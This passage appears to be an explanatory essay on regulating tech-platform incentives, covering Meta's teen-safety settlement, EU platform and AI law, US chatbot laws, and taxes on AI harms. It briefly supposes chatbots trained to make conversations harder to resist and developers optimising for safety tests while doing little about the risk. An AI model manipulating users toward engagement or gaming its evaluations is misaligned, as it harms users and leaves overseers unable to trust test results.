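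The defaults are likely to matter more than the options. Instagram had earlier offered teenagers a prompt to take a break, and 0.165% of them turned it on. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's teen well-being team, testified about the figure at the trial. According to Platformer, he had raised the problem with his manager, who replied that "the team exists partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". If his account is right, the threat of damages led Meta to offer safety features without much concern for whether anyone used them.

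Damages give a company a reason to study harm it might prevent, but liability that depends on what the company knows can discourage it from finding out. American law, for example, requires a company to get a parent's permission before collecting data from a child it knows is under 13. The states alleged that Meta's researchers took care to avoid identifying such children in their studies. The settlement partly addresses this problem by setting up an independent research foundation, with which Meta will share data from users who consent.

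### How much the settlement costs Meta

Meta took a charge of $9.89 billion in the third quarter, against revenue of $64.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The charge is roughly what the guaranteed $12.7 billion, including Texas's share, is worth today if Meta pays it in ten equal yearly instalments and the interest rate is 5%. Operating profit fell to $12.99 billion but would have been $22.88 billion without the charge, higher than a year earlier. Revenue beat Wall Street's forecasts, as Patton (2026) noted in *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. The full $18 billion is about 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

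The settlement payments alone might not have led Meta to change its product. At trial, the states alleged that Meta had estimated that hiding like counts would cut its advertising revenue by 1%, and had then declined to make this the default. At the third quarter's pace, 1% of advertising revenue is about $2.5 billion a year, while the settlement averages at most $1.8 billion a year. A company comparing only these two sums would keep showing the counts and pay the settlement. Hiding them only from American teenagers should cost far less than 1% of advertising revenue, which may be why Meta could accept that change.

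The instalments also don't depend on how long teenagers scroll from now on, so they are a fixed cost and don't change which x is most profitable. But the court's order changes the product directly, and the prospect of further suits can change later decisions. The states had sought roughly $200 billion. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) mentions a separate $25 billion ruling against Meta in New Mexico and a warning from Meta's finance chief about more trials over young users.

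The published terms don't change what Meta's ranking system optimises during the two hours of daily use that remain. The limit could even make each minute more valuable to the company. But some terms remove tools for raising engagement, such as late-night notifications, and the auditor could notice if Meta replaced them with others.

Meta says that restricted teenagers move to other apps, so the deal makes about $5.3 billion payable only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar restrictions and make matching payments. The daily limit would then fall to one hour per app and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., both for ten years instead of five. Shared rules address each company's fear of losing users if it acts alone, but they also let Meta influence the rules for its competitors. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* lists the criticism that this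 is "regulatory capture via litigation", along with worries about privacy and the objection that a law imposing some of the same changes would violate free speech.

### Duties to assess effects on society

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to look for harm before it happens, whereas a lawsuit usually comes afterward. The act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most other online services since February 2024. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how its design, including its recommender system, affects elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. It must then reduce the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue, which for Meta in 2025 would have been about $12 billion.

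This duty addresses the ignorance that incentives produce by making the video site find out whether the harm to other people from each unit of x is 4 or 40. The act doesn't set how much weight the site must give that harm. It requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and the company first judges what that means. Facebook's researchers had already measured the effects of reshares in 2020, and Zuckerberg still refused changes that would noticeably lower engagement. Under the act, a regulator could at least ask to see the measurements and challenge that decision.

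The EU's Digital Services Act has changed a product with an unusually plain incentive. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, which they could exchange for vouchers. The European Commission, which enforces the act, opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks before launch. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

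Ordinary feeds have been slower to change. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers, not for what X's algorithm promotes. In February 2026, two and a half years after the act began to apply to the largest platforms, the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the rules on addictive design.

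The EU's AI Act puts a similar duty on developers. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have had to assess and reduce that risk. Such risks include harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses one. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers. Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, were due to start at the same time, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027.

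A duty to assess models tends to produce better evidence about sudden, identifiable dangers than about slow social ones. Developers can test whether a model helps someone build a weapon. It is harder to test before release whether the model will make a million users slightly worse at apologising, and the result also depends on what deployers do with it.

### Rules about a design or a goal

A rule about a specific feature needs much less measurement, because an inspector can check the feature in an afternoon. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support, to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. A California law on the same products, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. They must also remind users they know are minors, at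 least every three hours, to take a break. The California law lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

But the company can comply and keep its old objective. If a chatbot must suggest a break every three hours, a team rewarded for daily users can still train it to make the next conversation harder to resist. An early draft of the California bill would also have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use, which is close to regulating the objective itself. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

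Such a rule would have been difficult to enforce. A company told not to maximise time spent can reward return visits, and if told not to reward those, it can reward thumbs-up clicks that predict return visits. A regulator would need access to the finished chatbot, the reward signals, the launch criteria and perhaps the internal memos. Bans on recognisable practices are easier to defend in court, though they leave more loopholes.

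The Digital Markets Act, a European competition law for the largest platforms, required Meta to offer Europeans a version of its services with ads that are less personalised. Meta (2026) told analysts that users began to see the changes in the first quarter. The company believes the changes go well beyond what the law requires and is appealing the European Commission's decision. This design rule reduces how much data the advertising system can use, but the system's goal is still to sell advertising.

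The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can stop unfair or deceptive practices without a new law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned of significant costs and of changes to how it designs its models.

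The FTC can pursue a company that breaks its published promises, which gives outsiders some power to hold companies to documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. A practice is legally unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. This test is close to an economist's comparison of harms and benefits, but it centres on consumers, so residents of a street like Hall Lane would need other legal grounds to sue.

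### Which harms a tax could price

A tax makes a company count the harm before anyone is hurt or sues. If the video site owes 4 for each unit of x, it maximises 10x − x² − 4x and picks x = 3. The authority has to measure x and estimate the harm per unit, but the estimate can be rough. A tax of 2 leads the site to pick x = 4, which raises the total benefit to society from 5 to 8, out of a possible 9. Setting the tax too high is riskier because it can erase the gain. A tax of 8 cuts x to 1, where the total is 5, the same as with no tax.

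*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines how governments might tax AI. It gives three reasons for such taxes: to discourage harm, to compensate the people who bear it and to pay for regulators. A tax that serves one of these purposes well may serve another badly. The table shows how some of the harms discussed in the paper might fit these purposes.

| Harm | What a government could tax | Main difficulty |
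|---|---|---|
| Higher power and water bills near data centres | Electricity and water that the centres use | A gallon does more harm in a dry region |
| Job losses and lost payroll taxes | Spending on AI services, or unusually high profits | A tax on services also hits tools that assist workers |
| Lost income for artists and writers | Human-made training data, with credits for paying creators | Credits may favour a few large deals or many tiny payments |
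| Misinformation | Unusually high profits of the largest developers | The tax is the same whether the content is true or false |
| Privacy loss and discrimination | Probably nothing | A price suggests that some violations are acceptable |

Data centres are the easiest case because utilities already meter their electricity use. In June 2025 one Ohio utility told households to expect bills to rise by $27, partly because of data centres. The state's regulator has since made large centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. An exaggerated forecast now costs a centre money, so its planners have a reason to avoid one. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

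A tax on output is poorly suited to reducing the harms from feeds and chatbots. If a government taxed developers for every token, the small piece of text in which a model reads and writes, a flattering answer would be taxed the same as a frank one of equal length, so the tax would give developers no reason to train for frankness. It might encourage shorter answers, but it would also raise the price of useful ones. The automation tax in the layoff model is better targeted because it charges for replacing a worker, but officials would have to determine whether a system replaces workers or assists them.

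Faivre and Cen suggest lower taxes for developers whose systems do well on public safety or fairness tests. This would tie the tax more closely to developers' behaviour, but developers would also have a reason to optimise for the test itself. Faivre and Cen warn that a company could pass it while doing little to reduce the risk.

### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

The right tax on an activity that makes a disaster more likely is the increase in probability multiplied by the damage the disaster would cause. If a training run might raise the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by anything from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the tax should be between $5 million and $500 million. Experience can't narrow this range much before the disaster happens, and afterward it is too late for the tax to matter.

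A tax has one advantage over liability in this case. The government collects it before any harm occurs, so a later bankruptcy doesn't limit what the company pays. But if the right charge was $500 million and the government set it at $5 million, a developer would pay and go ahead, and the revenue would not undo the harm that followed. Faivre and Cen consider taxing the unusually high profits of the largest developers. The revenue could pay for inspectors, but a careful developer and a reckless one with the same profits would owe the same amount.

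A limit on an activity is usually safer than a charge when setting the charge slightly too low could allow an enormous loss. This reasoning underlies safety standards for nuclear plants and proposals, such as Amodei's, to let the government block risky training. A limit is also hard to set, because someone must judge where danger begins. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, for example, is easy to check but only loosely related to what a model can do.

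### When the remedy costs more than the harm

Companies know more about their products than courts or officials do. The video-site example suggests that a modest charge can still do good when the estimate of harm is half the true figure, so uncertainty about the harm is more a reason to set the charge cautiously than to set none. The lack of information is a bigger problem where the regulator can't observe the activity at all, so rules that give auditors and researchers access to data should come early. X's fine for obstructing researchers may eventually matter more than its size suggests.

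Regulation can burden small companies more than large ones, which can afford lawyers and compliance teams. The Digital Services Act partly avoids this by keeping its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million users. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes are also easier for small firms, because they already file tax returns. But a large developer might pass a tax on to the smaller businesses that rent its models. It can also afford to lobby for exemptions, while the people who would benefit from the tax are mostly too scattered to lobby against them.

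The risk that firms will relocate is a strong objection to a local tax on computing, but a weak one to rules about how a product treats its users. A developer can train a model in another country if electricity taxes rise at home, which is why Faivre and Cen favour coordination between governments and see advantages in taxing use. But Meta cannot avoid rules protecting American teenagers by moving abroad, because those users would still be in the United States. TikTok likewise had to withdraw its rewards for users in Europe.

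The hardest objection is that a tax or rule aimed at a harm can also reduce benefits that companies already have too little reason to provide. In the version of the example where viewers gain 6x that the site can't charge for, the total is highest when x is 6. A tax of 4 cuts x from 5 to 3 and lowers the total from 35 to 27, even though the tax exactly matches the harm. Something like this may have happened with the EU's data protection law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that about a third of the apps in Google's store left after the law took effect and that launches of new apps fell by half. The paper did not put a value on the privacy that users gained, so the law may still have done more good than harm.

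A charge or rule does less damage when it applies to the harmful feature instead of the whole product. A limit on autoplay and notifications after midnight leaves a video site free to make better videos, and a rule against false refund promises doesn't stop a shop from using a chatbot. A tax on every video or every token would fall on good and bad uses alike.
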